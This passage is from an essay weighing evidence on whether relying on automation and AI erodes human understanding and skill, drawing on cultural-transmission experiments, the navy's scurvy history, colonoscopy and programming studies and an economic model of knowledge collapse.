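The first players in the chains finished with wheels that averaged 123.6 metres an hour, or about 29 seconds for the track. The fifth players averaged 145.7 metres an hour, or about 25 seconds. The fastest possible wheel would have reached about 154 metres an hour, so four handovers closed roughly 70% of the gap between the first players' wheels and the fastest possible one. Understanding did not improve, with the first players scoring an average of 4.60 out of 10 and the fifth players 4.47, both only slightly better than guessing.

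Derex and colleagues then ran another 14 chains in which players could also write down a theory for their successor. The wheels improved at about the same rate as before. Of the 56 players who inherited a theory, only 6 received one that covered both facts, while 32 received one that covered just one fact. Those 32 did better on questions about the fact in their theory and worse on questions about the other. They had mostly tried wheels that fit their theory, so they had little chance to discover the other fact.

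François Osiurak's team in Lyon disagreed with this result. *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, on Springer Nature Communities, describes a weakness the team found in the test. For each pair of wheels, players could also answer "no difference", which was never correct. Players who expected the three answers to be equally common would have chosen it about a third of the time and lost those marks. The team rebuilt the wheel, wrote longer tests without that option, and found that players' understanding rose along with the wheel's speed.

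*Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (Högberg, Lombard and colleagues, 2024) describes a third version of the experiment, run in Gothenburg with 90 people. The researchers used the ten pairs, again without a "no difference" option, but also marked the players' written theories from 0 to 4. Scores on the pairs rose only slightly and did not correlate with wheel speed. The theories improved clearly over the first four players in a chain, and better theories correlated with faster wheels. Högberg and colleagues concluded that the original test was flawed, because players had practised building wheels but were tested on comparing them. The fifth players wrote worse theories, probably because they knew that nobody would read them.

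The original finding that understanding did not improve therefore looks unreliable. The more modest claim, that people can improve a device a great deal while understanding it poorly, holds in all three versions, since most of the theories in Lille were wrong or incomplete and the wheels still came close to the maximum. But players did have some understanding of the wheel. Morin points out in Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It* that they avoided settings that would have made it worse in every way, so they weren't moving the weights at random.

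Conditions in the laboratory were also extremely favorable for a tradition. The players learned the exact result of each change in less than a minute, and the track stayed the same. A Tukanoan baker who left out a step might not find out for twenty years.

### What bow makers know

Boyd also helped study the question among the Hadza, who live partly by hunting in northern Tanzania. ASU News' *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies* (2021) describes how Jacob Harris and Brian Wood lived with Hadza hunters for several months and interviewed 64 skilled bow makers, aged 15 to 77, in five camps. They asked about the effects of small changes to a bow, such as whether an arrow would fly faster or slower if the bow were harder to draw or had more space between the string and the wood. Harris, Boyd and Wood compared the answers with what engineers and experimenters have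 found.

The bow makers understood some of the trade-offs but not others. Custom seemed to have settled some features of the bow that the makers could not justify by performance. Older men did not understand more than younger ones, and no group of experts stood out, which is surprising if people learn the reasons through long practice. The questions were verbal, and a man may have a feel for brace height that he can't express as a prediction. But the study involved real makers who had used their tools since early childhood, and its result is close to the more modest interpretation of the wheel experiments.

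*Cultural evolution* (2021), a commentary on the study, says it suggests that sophisticated technology can evolve without complete causal understanding. That is surely right, but it is easy to accept because few engineers understand anything completely. Harris himself doubts that the two theories exclude each other. Partial knowledge also helps when something changes, as it did with the flood wall. For example, a bow maker who knows how draw weight affects an arrow can adjust if the usual wood becomes scarce.

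### Lemons and limes

The history of scurvy is a harder test, because a large modern institution lost a remedy that worked despite keeping careful records. Scurvy comes from a lack of vitamin C, and for centuries it killed many sailors. In 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind tried six treatments, each on a pair of sick men, and the pair who ate oranges and lemons recovered fastest. The Royal Navy began issuing lemon juice widely in 1795, and within a few years scurvy had almost disappeared from the fleet. Nobody knew why the juice worked, though many doctors thought it was the acid.

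In the 1860s the Royal Navy replaced Mediterranean lemons with limes from British colonies in the West Indies. Limes are at least as sour as lemons, so anyone who believed that acid prevented scurvy would have expected them to work just as well. When Harriette Chick and her colleagues in London compared the juices on animals in 1918, they found that fresh lime juice gave only about a quarter as much protection as lemon juice. Preserved lime juice, which the sailors drank, gave almost none.

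The navy did not notice because ships had changed too. Scurvy takes at least a month without vitamin C to appear, and often longer. By the 1860s, steam had shortened voyages so much that most crews reached port and fresh food before scurvy could appear. Very few sailors fell ill, and the new juice got part of the credit.

Polar expeditions still kept men away from fresh food for months. In 1875 George Nares led a naval expedition towards the North Pole with plenty of lime juice aboard, but dozens of his men developed scurvy. An official inquiry blamed him for sending out sledge parties without juice, although the crews had drunk it all winter. Twenty years later, a British party in the Arctic stayed healthy on fresh bear meat while the crew of its supply ship fell ill on preserved meat and lime juice. Doctors took this to mean that tainted meat caused scurvy. Robert Falcon Scott's men therefore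 inspected their tins carefully on his first Antarctic expedition, but they still got scurvy in 1902. They recovered on fresh seal meat, which was consistent with the tainted-meat theory, but the real reason was that fresh meat contains a little vitamin C. Progress came in 1907, when Axel Holst and Theodor Frølich in Norway happened to feed a restricted diet to guinea pigs, one of the few animals that cannot make vitamin C.

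The navy's remedy worked for more than sixty years without a correct theory. During that time the juice stayed roughly the same, and a crew on a long voyage would have noticed a bad batch within months. Then the navy switched from lemons to limes at about the same time as voyages became shorter, so failures no longer showed up quickly. Either change alone would probably have done little harm, because limes would have failed visibly on a long voyage and lemons would have kept working on a short one. A practice that people don't understand is reliable while circumstances stay the same and mistakes show up quickly, but people who don't know the reasons for it also find it hard to tell when either condition no longer holds.

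A wrong explanation may have been worse than none. A navy that knew only that lemons worked might have hesitated to replace them, but the acid theory made the replacement look safe. The players in Lille who inherited a partial theory were in a similar position.

No one in 1795 could have explained why lemons prevented scurvy, so the navy lost a remedy it had never understood. The case is therefore not an example of hollowing-out, just as aspirin was not, although it is often told as a story of forgotten knowledge. It does bear on premise 4, because it shows that a danger can go unnoticed while few people are ill.

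### Where the understanding goes

People have also given up understanding they once had, usually without regret. In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, Heidari and Mohseni (2026) raise an objection to their own argument based on such losses. Few physicians can derive the results their instruments rely on, and few researchers work out by hand what their statistical software computes. Science has absorbed these losses and many others, so why should AI be different?

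Heidari and Mohseni of Carnegie Mellon University do not think everyone must understand everything. They would let doctors use a drug that works in trials before anyone knows how it works, as doctors did with general anaesthesia for more than a century and still do with lithium. They would have scientists record such a result as verified but not yet understood. They want to protect the scientific community's collective ability to explain its claims, challenge them and keep the skills this requires, without depending on a particular AI system.

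They give two reasons why AI is different. First, when people stopped doing a task in the past, the understanding it needed usually passed to other people, such as specialists, toolmakers and teachers, whom anyone could question. AI can take over a task without any human holding that understanding. Second, earlier tools automated single steps and left people to judge the result, whereas AI can also do the checking and criticism that people would otherwise use to catch its errors.

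History supports the objection, since societies have repeatedly given up pieces of understanding and become richer. But how far this history applies to AI depends on why the losses did so little harm. If they did little harm because somebody else still had the understanding, the history is no guide to a case in which nobody has it.

A better argument for the first reply than the one Heidari and Mohseni give comes from comparing language models with pocket calculators. The engineers who designed calculators had to understand arithmetic, so it could not die out merely because clerks stopped adding up columns. But engineers can train a language model that produces a sound rule about taps without knowing any plumbing, so building the model does not guarantee that they have the understanding its users lose.

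Understanding can disappear in this way, but Heidari and Mohseni do not count how often it has, or how often it passed to other people before AI. It was not always passed on then either. By 1972, the targeting systems Weizenbaum described had outlasted the people who understood them. When an AI system drafted the seven-day rule for the health office, microbiologists still knew the facts about standing water, and their textbooks were still in the library. The office lost its own knowledge of how those facts applied to its rule, which is a smaller and more ordinary loss. If an AI system produces something that no human had ever worked out, such as a proof no mathematician can follow, it has not displaced any understanding. That case is closer to aspirin in 1900, which people used before anyone knew how it worked.

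 Still, people did find that fault in the end, because they could take the practice apart and try the juices separately.

In *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, Schliesser (2026) worries about that kind of learning, though he thinks the problem is old. No ruler or manager can follow every step behind an organisation's results, and since the eighteenth century much of governing has consisted of managing this ignorance with auditors, courts and specialists. He thinks language models make the problem worse because they replace steps that someone could have inspected. Investigators can use the wreckage and flight recorder to trace the cause of an aeroplane crash, but when a language model contributes to a failure, they may see which output did the damage without being able to say what produced it.

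One commenter under Schliesser's post objected that he didn't know how his refrigerator or mountain bike worked either. Another replied that his ignorance was irrelevant, because the question was whether experts in the field could work out why something had failed. That is also the right question to ask about Whitehead's and Hardwig's examples, and it makes the dispute about particular practices. A third commenter noted that people can examine a model by giving it test questions with known answers. This helps, but it requires someone who knows the answers.

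Heidari and Mohseni make the stronger case on the principle that losing understanding is much less serious when another person still has it. They have not shown that AI is already causing losses on a large scale where nobody still has it. How serious the loss is for the health office depends on the microbiologist it could still call. She learned her subject partly because offices like this one used to need people who knew it, and if they stop calling, fewer students may have a reason to learn it.

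## What relying on AI does to individual reasoning and skill

Premise 2 is that people who leave reasoning to machines lose the ability to rebuild it, or never acquire it. The clearest explanation of why this might be true comes from industrial control rooms.

### The operator who hardly ever operates

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described plants in which a computer handled routine control while a person watched. The designers had automated everything they could, often because they considered people unreliable, but they left the operator to notice when the computer went wrong and take over.

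Taking over from automatic controls requires more skill than running the plant on an ordinary day, because something unusual has happened. But the operator has had hardly any practice. Suppose the temperature in a tank is climbing. Someone who controls the tank by hand every day opens the cooling valve a little and waits, because he knows how slowly the tank responds. After two years of watching a screen, he may open the valve too far, then close it when the temperature plunges, and set the temperature swinging. Bainbridge thought that knowledge suffers too, because people retrieve it quickly only if they use it often, and they learn whether their ideas about a plant are right only by acting on them.

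The operator also needs to know what the plant is doing at that moment. People who ran plants by hand used to come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this, but an emergency leaves no time for that. Expecting operators to watch constantly isn't realistic either, because experiments had shown that people can't monitor a display well for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it.

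Bainbridge noticed that the first supervisors of automated plants had learned the work by doing it manually. The plants depended on that skill, which later supervisors would never acquire. Deskilling is therefore a danger mainly for the first generation. She also concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

Bainbridge based this argument on industrial experience and did not test it in an experiment. She suggests remedies, such as letting operators take control for a short time in each shift or training them on a simulator, as airlines do with pilots. Operators therefore need not lose their skill when their work is automated, as long as someone pays for the practice.

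*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a 2018 study by the information-systems researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila about accountants who had used an automated accounting system, which contained no AI, for more than a decade. When they lost the system, they found that they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

Supervision can also fail before anyone has lost a skill. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews experiments in which people reading medical images became much less accurate when the AI gave them a wrong suggestion, and a trial in which wrong advice misled even doctors trained to use AI. These doctors presumably had the skill to judge the cases correctly alone but did not use it, so their mistakes are not yet evidence for premise 2.

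### Doctors on the days without AI

Colonoscopy is a good place to look for deskilling because hospitals already count how often doctors find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The doctor looks for them by moving a camera through the bowel. An AI system can analyze the video and draw a box around anything suspicious.

"Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy" (Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system and then used it for some examinations but not others. The 19 doctors had each done at least 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the system arrived, and in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without AI in the three months after. The difference is six fewer patients in every hundred, with a wide statistical margin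 of 1.6 to 10.5 fewer, according to HMP Global Learning Network, a medical news service.

Nobody assigned patients at random to be examined before or after the change, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, warned against blaming AI alone, noting that the centres carried out 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. Busier doctors may have been more tired. The later patients examined without AI may also have differed from earlier patients in ways that adjusting for age and sex did not account for.

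Yuichi Mori, one of Budzyń's co-authors, also worked on a Norwegian trial that found no such effect, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026). The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they lost access to it. The researchers measured how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. The six experienced doctors did so in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. The rate for the seven inexperienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. Once the researchers had adjusted for differences between patients, the inexperienced doctors were no better or worse at the end than before they had used AI, so they had apparently not learned anything from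 it either.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when their unaided work got worse, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may therefore be temporary. A doctor used to seeing a box on the screen may look less carefully without one, then recover the habit of looking carefully within weeks. Budzyń's team also suspected that the doctors had lost focus and motivation, which is different from losing skill.

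The Norwegian count included only growths of at least 5 millimetres, so it may also have missed the ones that matter most for this question. In a trial Sánchez reviews, the share of patients found to have adenomas of up to 5 millimetres rose from 26.5% to 33.7% with AI. If doctors come to depend on AI to find very small growths, the Norwegian count will not show it. The Norwegian figures for experienced doctors are also compatible with anything from a 24% fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12% rise, and the Polish figures with a fall of between 11% and 47%. A modest fall would therefore be consistent with both.

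Pedersen and colleagues also mention a three-year study by Okumura and others, in which doctors' detection without AI did not decline after AI arrived. But doctors may improve over three years for other reasons, which could hide a loss of skill.

None of these studies measured the ability to rebuild reasoning. Finding a polyp is mostly a visual task, and a doctor who misses one can still explain why doctors remove them. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review of research on AI and skill, also notes that Budzyń's system was not generative and that the study covered a single specialty. An image detector that marks spots is quite different from a language model that drafts the seven-day rule.

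### Programmers learning a new tool

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied people who did not have the skill yet. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, ready-made Python code for programs that do several things at once. The programmers had 35 minutes for two tasks, one of them to write a timer that prints every passing second while other parts of the program run. Half had an AI assistant that could produce a complete and correct solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

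The programmers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and those without it averaged 67%, according to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The gap in the paper is slightly smaller, at 4.15 points out of 27. That is about 15%, although the paper reports it as 17%. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Anthropic sells AI systems for programming, so it had little commercial reason to hope for this result.

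The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. The programmers without AI had encountered more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which is probably how they learned to recognise them. Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had been programming for at least seven years. At every level of experience, those with AI scored lower on average.

Shen and Tamkin then watched the screen recordings and grouped the AI users by how they had worked. Four programmers who had the AI write everything finished in under 20 minutes and scored 39%. Four others who kept asking it to check and repair their code took 31 minutes and scored 24%. Seven asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves. They took 22 minutes and scored 65%, about the same as the programmers without AI. Two had the AI write the code and then asked it questions about the code,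 and they scored 86%.

Two people are too few to base a training programme on. The programmers also chose how to use the assistant, so perhaps curious people ask more questions and would have scored well anyway. The recordings do show that some people used AI and still learned about as much as those who didn't use it.

This quiz comes closer than a polyp count to measuring the ability to rebuild reasoning, because finding an error in code requires some idea of why correct code works. But the programmers took it minutes after the tasks, and it covered the same seven concepts. The study did not test whether they could design something new with Trio a month later.

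*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) reports an experiment in which 55 students did a programming task, either with ChatGPT or without AI, and were quizzed on it both before and after a 48-hour delay. The ChatGPT group scored higher on the task (89% to 69%) but lower on the first quiz (41% to 53%) and after the delay (39% to 52%). These students had taken in less to begin with rather than forgotten faster, which looks like a failure to acquire knowledge. However, the quiz was partly a memory test. One question asked students to recall a line of their own code, which a programmer can forget and still work out again.

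### Fifteen minutes of fractions

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger set of experiments, which tested whether briefly using AI makes people worse at something they already know. The researchers recruited 1,222 Americans online. In the first experiment, participants worked through 12 fraction problems, either alone or with an AI assistant that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems. People who had used AI solved 57% of these, compared with 74% for those who had worked alone. The AI group also skipped more problems (20% against 11%), which Liu and colleagues took as a sign that they gave up more easily.

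The researchers explain a flaw in their comparison. They excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. A person who could not do fractions would fail this check without AI but pass it with AI by copying the answers, so more weak participants stayed in the AI group.

The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone on three easy problems before anybody used AI. The gap shrank, with the AI group getting 71% of problems right and the others 77%, a difference of about a fifth of a problem per person on a three-problem test. The AI group skipped 10% of problems and the others 7%, which could be chance. The gaps were larger again in a third experiment, on reading comprehension, where the AI group got 76% of questions right and skipped 8%, while the others got 89% right and skipped 1%.

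A small loss of unaided performance therefore seems fairly well supported, but the claim about persistence has weaker support, because the largest experiment did not confirm it. Participants also received the same pay whether or not their answers were right, so they lost no money by skipping questions. Someone whose job depends on the answer might try harder.

It is also not clear that anyone lost a skill. Just before the test, the people without AI had practised on 11 or 12 fraction problems, while many of those with AI had copied the answers. An adult who last added fractions at school will do better after a warm-up. The AI group may only have missed that warm-up, and with a quarter of an hour of practice they might have matched the other group's scores.

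Liu and colleagues also asked people in the second experiment how they had used the assistant. The 61% who mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the test problems. Those who asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, close to the 77% solved by the group that had no assistant. The few who said they had not used the assistant at all solved 89%, although they had worked under almost the same conditions as the group without one. That difference probably reflects who they were. The same may be true of the people who asked for hints, so their score doesn't show that hints are harmless.

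*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found a similar pattern with logic puzzles. People asked for help more often when it was cheaper, and those who asked did worse once it was gone. Making help slightly more expensive might therefore protect learning, but this is uncertain because, as before, the people who asked may be the ones who found the puzzles hard.

Participants in Liu's experiments took the test immediately after losing access to the AI, so no one knows whether they would still have done worse the next morning. The fraction test also measured only whether they got the right answer. A person can solve (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6 using rules learned at school without being able to explain why the rules work.

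### Essays and electrodes

The study that popularized the phrase "cognitive debt" is one of the weakest. In "Your Brain on ChatGPT" (2025), Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues divided 54 people into three groups and used electrodes to record their brain activity as they wrote short essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tools. After the first essay, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users could not correctly quote a sentence from it, compared with 2 of 18 in each of the other groups. Activity in different parts of the brain appeared most strongly connected in people who wrote without tools and least in those who used ChatGPT.

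These three sessions could not test for a lasting effect, because each group kept its own tool. A fourth session tested for one by having people switch, but only 18 of the 54 participants took part. Nine of them had used ChatGPT and now wrote without help. Their brain connections were weaker than those of practised unaided writers, and seven of the nine could not quote from their essays. But they were writing unaided for the first time in the study, while the comparison group had already done so three times, so some of the difference may come from familiarity with the task.

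In a published comment, Stankovic and colleagues criticised the study's small sample, its analysis of the brain recordings and inconsistencies in its reported results. The analysis is hard to do well because it involves so many comparisons. The 32 electrodes give 992 connections, counting each direction separately, and the researchers examined several frequency bands. At the usual 5% threshold, about 50 connections in each band would appear to differ by chance alone without a correction, and even with one, nine people is a very small number to analyse.

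A more basic problem is that weaker brain connections during tool use show only that the brain is doing something different, and perhaps less. The same is presumably true of the engineer with her calculator, who has lost no reasoning ability. The writers' failure to quote their essays is easier to interpret, but it concerns memory for wording. A better test would have been to ask them to defend their essays against an objection they had not seen.

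A randomised trial by Fan and colleagues (2025) did measure knowledge. *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* (2026) describes how 117 university students in the trial improved an essay with different kinds of support. The ChatGPT group's essays improved most, but those students did not learn significantly more about the subject than the others, or apply it better elsewhere. This supports O'Sullivan's point that a good essay is no longer much evidence about its writer, but it does not show that AI made any student less capable.

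### When the machine teaches

The same technology can make students better or worse at a subject, depending partly on how it responds when they ask for the answer. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested this in "Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning" (2025), with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey. In each of four mathematics sessions, a teacher went over a topic, the students practised, and then they took an exam without notes or AI. Some practised with their books, some with a plain chatbot based on GPT-4, and some with a guarded version. The researchers gave the guarded version the correct solutions and common mistakes, and instructed it to give hints without revealing the answer.

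During practice, pupils with the plain chatbot scored 48% higher than those with only books, and pupils with the guarded chatbot scored 127% higher. In the exam, pupils who had used the plain chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had used only books, while pupils who had used the guarded chatbot did about as well as the book group. The guarded chatbot's hints prevented the harm but apparently didn't help pupils learn more than they would have with books alone.

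Pupils with the plain chatbot did not think they had learned less, as one would expect from Rozenblit and Keil's work on zips and locks. The practice scores would also have misled teachers who judged by them. The plain chatbot got only about half of the problems right, and a model from 2026 would make far fewer mistakes. Pupils would then copy fewer wrong answers but have less reason to check.

An AI tutor produced a much better result in a Harvard physics course. Greg Kestin and colleagues, in "AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning" (2025), gave 194 students one lesson with the tutor at home and another in a class where students worked on problems together. Half had the tutor for the first topic and half for the second. The students typically learned more than twice as much with the tutor, in less time. The teaching staff had given the tutor worked solutions, and it took students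 through them one step at a time. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) emphasises that students had to complete the reasoning themselves. It also notes that the tests came straight after the lessons, so a later test might have given a different result.

Bastani compared the guarded chatbot with practising alone, and Kestin compared the tutor with a class, so the studies don't show directly which tutor was better. Harvard students may also be more inclined to follow an explanation to the end.

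The best evidence against a general harm comes from students who used ordinary AI without guardrails. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had undergraduates at Middlebury College study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it under supervision, with or without AI. All the students then took tests without AI. Those who had been given AI scored higher, and they still had an advantage a week later, though a smaller one. They had also spent less time writing and more time reading and searching for information, and they enjoyed the work more.

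The advantage lasted for students who used AI as a tutor and faded for those who had it write for them. This fits the recordings of Shen and Tamkin's programmers. It also suggests why the overall results differ so much. The pupils in Turkey needed to learn to carry out a procedure, and the chatbot carried it out for them. The students at Middlebury needed to learn about a topic, and an assistant that finds and explains facts leaves more time for that. If so, AI may help people most with knowledge they can get by reading and least with skills they can gain only by practice.

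*Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* reports that Gu and Yan pooled 19 studies of AI in education and found that AI improved academic performance on average, though the results varied greatly. Such an average is hard to interpret when performance can mean either a better assignment or a better unaided exam.

Designers can try to change both an assistant's answers and how people use it. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that people hand over less of their thinking when feedback makes them reflect on it, but it remains to be shown that they understand more afterwards. A chatbot with guardrails also works only if pupils cannot open one without them in another window. In two of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, between a quarter and a third of the programmers who had agreed to work without AI used it anyway.

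### Months and years

Most of these experiments lasted less than two hours, but premise 2 concerns years. So far, delayed tests mostly suggest that people learn less when they use AI. In "ChatGPT as a Cognitive Crutch" (2025), André Barcaui had one group of undergraduates study with ChatGPT and another without it, then gave them a surprise test 45 days later. The students who had used ChatGPT scored about 58%, and the others about 69%. The test measured only what students remembered, but the study is still among the better evidence that the effect of a single piece of work can last for weeks.

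The largest study followed 26,811 secondary-school students in China for 30 months. According to *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), Strömberg and colleagues estimated that students got higher homework marks but lower closed-book exam marks after they took up AI, and later did worse in entrance examinations. Homework scores alone would not have revealed the decline, which is the pattern premise 4 describes, but the schools' own exams did. Because the study was not an experiment, no statistical method can completely rule out that students took up AI because they were losing interest in school and would have done worse in the exams anyway.

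*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* also describes a several-week study by Rani and colleagues. Participants' accuracy on new questions immediately after using AI fell over the weeks, but their accuracy before each session did not detectably change. Everyone used AI, so we can't tell what would have happened without it.

The evidence from competitive programmers covers a longer period and is more mixed. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of the practice site Codeforces from 2018 to 2025, looking for a pattern in their practice that it associates with AI use. Ordinary users who showed the pattern more strongly tended to improve more slowly. This was not true of users who had qualified for elite contests, and for some of them a shift towards the pattern was associated with better results in contests where AI was forbidden. The paper attributes this to the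 contests selecting people who use AI to add to their practice and excluding those who use it as a replacement. That seems plausible, but it also means that the successful users are a poor guide to how AI would affect everyone else.

Surveys add little to the evidence. One by Michael Gerlich, listed in *When AI performs, what remains?*, linked frequent use of AI tools with weaker critical thinking among 666 participants. But the participants rated their own thinking at a single point in time, and people who dislike hard thinking may simply use AI more.

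*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why better evidence is slow to arrive. Controlled experiments can measure whether people learn, but they are small. AI companies have records of enormous numbers of users, but only of what people get done, not what they become able to do. The paper does not claim that AI is already eroding learning on a large scale. To find out, researchers would have to test the same people without AI year after year and compare them with similar people who used it less.

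Evidence that people fail to acquire skills is therefore stronger than evidence that they lose them. Several randomised trials found that students and programmers learned less when AI did the work, whereas the best-known case of deskilling among experts is a before-and-after comparison that a later trial did not confirm. Rinta-Kahila's accountants remain a good example of real loss, but it happened over more than ten years, which is longer than language models have been in offices. Medical educators use the term "never-skilling" for trainees who rely on AI from the beginning and never learn to manage without it.

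### Skills and basic capacities

People who fear that AI is making everyone stupid are usually worried about capacities more basic than Trio or fractions, such as working memory, which holds a few things in mind while a person thinks about them. An engineer uses working memory when she keeps the flood level in her head while calculating the margin.

General mental abilities are hard to change. Monica Melby-Lervåg, Thomas Redick and Charles Hulme (2016) combined the results of 87 publications on working memory training. Participants got better at the exercises and at similar tasks, but showed no convincing improvement in reasoning, reading or arithmetic. If weeks of deliberate exercise do so little to strengthen general abilities, a few months of using a chatbot to write emails seems unlikely to weaken them much.

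This is only an inference, because a failure to raise something in adults doesn't prove that nothing can lower it, especially in children. Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob (2018) analysed data on more than 600,000 people and concluded that each additional year of education raises intelligence test scores by one to five points. Psychologists disagree about whether this reflects a basic capacity or skills that the tests happen to require. Either way, years of schoolwork seem to have an effect that a few weeks of memory exercises don't, so a child who leaves most of that work to AI may miss out on more than the content of the lessons.

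The distinction is fairly good news for adults. An accountant who has forgotten a routine task after ten years still has the ability she used to learn it, and can presumably relearn it if she has time, a reason and somebody who can still teach her.

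## How a community's shared understanding can shrink

A colleague, a textbook or an online forum can help the accountant only because somebody worked out how to do her task and shared the result, often in the course of other work. If fewer people do that, her loss becomes harder to repair, and premise 3, that nobody elsewhere in society makes up for the loss, becomes more likely to be true. Experiments on individuals can't show whether this is happening, and nobody can run an experiment on a whole society, so economists have mostly studied the question with models.

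### Knowledge as a by-product

The best-known model, from *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* by Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, distinguishes general knowledge, which a whole community can use, from context-specific knowledge, which concerns one case. A doctor, for example, needs to know both how a disease works and what the patient's symptoms are. The two kinds of knowledge are complements, meaning that each is worth more when there is more of the other. The model makes the extreme assumption that context-specific knowledge is worth nothing by itself, as when a doctor who has noted every symptom but doesn't know how diseases work can't treat anybody. General knowledge may be worth something alone, since a doctor who knows medicine can give basic treatment without a careful examination.

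People get both kinds of knowledge from the same effort. An engineer who traces a rare fault in her company's software gets a private signal, which is information about the system her employer pays her to fix. She also gets a public signal, which is information about faults of this type that would help other engineers if she wrote it up. The public signal adds very little to what the whole profession knows, so she ignores it when she decides how hard to work. The profession's general knowledge is therefore a by-product of thousands of people working on their own cases.

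In the model, AI gives advice about the particular case. If an AI system tells the engineer where the fault is, she gains less by looking for it herself, so she looks less. This is a sensible response, and at first her decisions get better. But as she looks less, she also contributes less to general knowledge, and in the basic version of the model the AI adds nothing to make up for it.

This matters mainly because, in the model, general knowledge goes out of date. The community is estimating something that keeps changing a little at random, and the estimate gets worse unless people keep taking new measurements. For example, new diseases appear, and banks invent new kinds of investment. In the health office's case, builders might switch to a new pipe material, and the textbook figures on bacteria would gradually stop applying to newly installed pipes.

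The model therefore describes a decline in the supply of up-to-date general knowledge, which people need as a starting point for rebuilding any useful reasoning. This is slightly different from losing the capacity to rebuild it, because nobody in the model forgets anything or becomes worse at thinking. Everyone can also draw freely on the community's general knowledge, so the official who knew no microbiology would do perfectly well as long as enough other people kept the field up to date.

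### A simplified version

A much simpler version with invented numbers shows how the parts fit together. General knowledge, G, starts at 1. The accuracy of the AI, a, lies between 0 and 1. Effort, e, cannot exceed 1. Three rules connect them:

- Effort is e = min(1, 2(1 − a)G).
- General knowledge in the next period is 0.98G + 0.02e.
- Decision quality is G × [1 − (1 − a)(1 − 0.6e)].

The first rule is that people try less when the AI is more accurate and when there is less general knowledge to make their effort worthwhile. The second is that 2% of general knowledge goes out of date each period, and effort replaces what is lost but replaces all of it only if e is 1. The third is that a decision is good if the general knowledge is right and either the AI or the person gets the facts of the case right. The AI gets them right with probability a. When it fails, the person's own effort succeeds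 with probability 0.6e.

If a is 0.4, the first rule would give an effort of 1.2, so people make the maximum effort of 1, and G stays at 1. The chance that both the AI and the person get the case wrong is 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24, so quality is 0.76.

Then a better AI arrives, with an accuracy of 0.6. Effort falls to 0.8, but the AI more than makes up for it, and decision quality rises from 0.76 to 0.792. G begins to fall by 0.4% a period, and quality falls with it, dropping below 0.76 in the ninth period after the change. The table shows decision quality at four levels of accuracy.

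| Periods after the change | a = 0.4 | a = 0.5 | a = 0.6 | a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.760 | 0.800 | 0.792 | 1.000 |
| 8 | 0.760 | 0.800 | 0.761 | 0.851 |
| 9 | 0.760 | 0.800 | 0.757 | 0.834 |
| 12 | 0.760 | 0.800 | 0.746 | 0.785 |
| 50 | 0.760 | 0.800 | 0.620 | 0.364 |

For eight periods after the better AI arrives, the community makes better decisions than it used to while its general knowledge declines. This is close to a hollowing-out, but it doesn't last, because the loss of knowledge eventually makes the community's decisions worse. If the real world works like this, premise 4, that ordinary measures of output do not show the loss, is true only for a while. Nobody knows the numbers needed to work out how many years that would be.

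### The trap

In the simplified version, a community can undo the damage by going back to less accurate AI. If AI accuracy returns to 0.4 after nine periods at 0.6, effort immediately returns to 1. General knowledge recovers slowly, regaining 2% of what is missing each period, so it needs about 34 periods to make up half the loss. Unlike the simplified version, the paper's model can also have a trap from which a community does not recover.

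The trap requires an elasticity of effort above 4. This elasticity measures how sharply people cut their effort when the reward for it falls. Above 4, a 10% fall in the reward cuts effort by more than a third, compared with about 10% at an elasticity of 1.

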